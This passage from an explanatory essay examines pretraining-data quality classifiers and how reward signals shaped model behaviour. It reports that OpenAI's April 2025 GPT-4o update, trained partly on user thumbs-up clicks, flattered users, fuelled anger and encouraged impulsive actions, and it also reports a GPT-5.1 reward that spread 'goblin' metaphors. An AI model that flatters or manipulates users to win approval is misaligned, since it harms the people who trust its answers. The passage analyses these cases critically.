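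The replica identified the source of new texts with 91.7 per cent accuracy, but its scores bore little relation to several human standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. On 12,100 English-language exam essays, the replica's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay's topic predicted the replica's scores far better than the marks did. In the school newspapers, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Newspapers from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also tended to score higher, though each effect was modest.

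The classifiers thus selected text that differed from ordinary web pages in the same way as the trusted set did. Selecting for this difference removes a lot of poor text, which is why moderate filtering helps, but text can have it without being good or resembling the trusted set overall. If the Ubuntu classifier learned anything, it likewise learned how its positive examples differed from the sampled negatives.

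### When the labels involve judgement

Other web filters learn from judgements of the pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares this classifier with DCLM's. Only about 10 per cent of the documents that at least one of them rated as high quality were rated that way by both. The comparison shows that two filters for "quality" can select very different documents, but it can't isolate the effect of sampled negatives, because the classifiers differ in their definition of quality and their design as well as in their labels.

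Classifiers trained on judged labels can still give pages higher scores for their style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers reacted more strongly. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages passed a common threshold only after the rewrite, though the rewrite may have made some of these pages clearer as well as changing their style.

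The labels were part of the problem. Students who rated 100 pages by the same instructions scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most with the rewrite.

Sampled negatives have a more obvious flaw, which is that some of them are good pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that many documents were well formed and informative even though a DCLM-style classifier gave them almost no chance of being high quality. One possible remedy is to choose the negatives more carefully. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes taking them from pages that scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles of a first classifier. These pages are typically fluent but not very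 useful, so a second classifier has to learn more than to recognise fluent text. Choosing negatives this way would have done little for fluency on Ubuntu, where the negatives were already fluent.

The discarded pages matter more when computing power is plentiful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, including one that kept only 2.1 per cent of the text after DCLM's full procedure. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss on other text collections after enough passes through the data. Large models even benefited from extra documents with shuffled words. The samples were tiny by commercial standards, but the result suggests that a filter's advantage depends on how much text a developer has the computing power to train on, as well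 as on the accuracy of the filter's labels.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks when training an update to its GPT-4o model. The update reached users by 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

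OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of its GPT‑4o update to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a longer explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user liked an answer but still be a poor guide to whether the answer was good for them.

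Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

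These clicks are human reactions to the generator's own answers, yet they helped push the model toward flattery, which its developer did not want. Flattery can be fluent, so the episode is not direct evidence about whether human labels protect grammar.

It is also impossible to tell how much the clicks contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the new reward but otherwise identically, which would have isolated the reward's effect. The company also chose what to disclose about its own mistake, and it gave neither the weight of the new reward nor a measure of how much sycophancy had increased.

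### A reward that favoured goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a reward that had changed the vocabulary of the company's models. It reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The creatures appeared in metaphors, which might be charming in one answer but became repetitive across many, much like the word "galactic" in the stories that Baldo and colleagues' model wrote.

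The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of this. But when the company compared answers to the same tasks during training, it found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. OpenAI does not disclose what data or judgements the reward was based on, so the case isn't evidence for or against human labels.

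The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Although the reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples and make the habit more common. Unlike a text filter, which can't create new pages, a generator trained on its own output can keep amplifying a small preference in the reward.

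The evidence is more specific than for GPT-4o because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered creature words out of the training data. Removing only the preference for creature words would have been a better test. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the account gives no figures for a later model trained with both changes.
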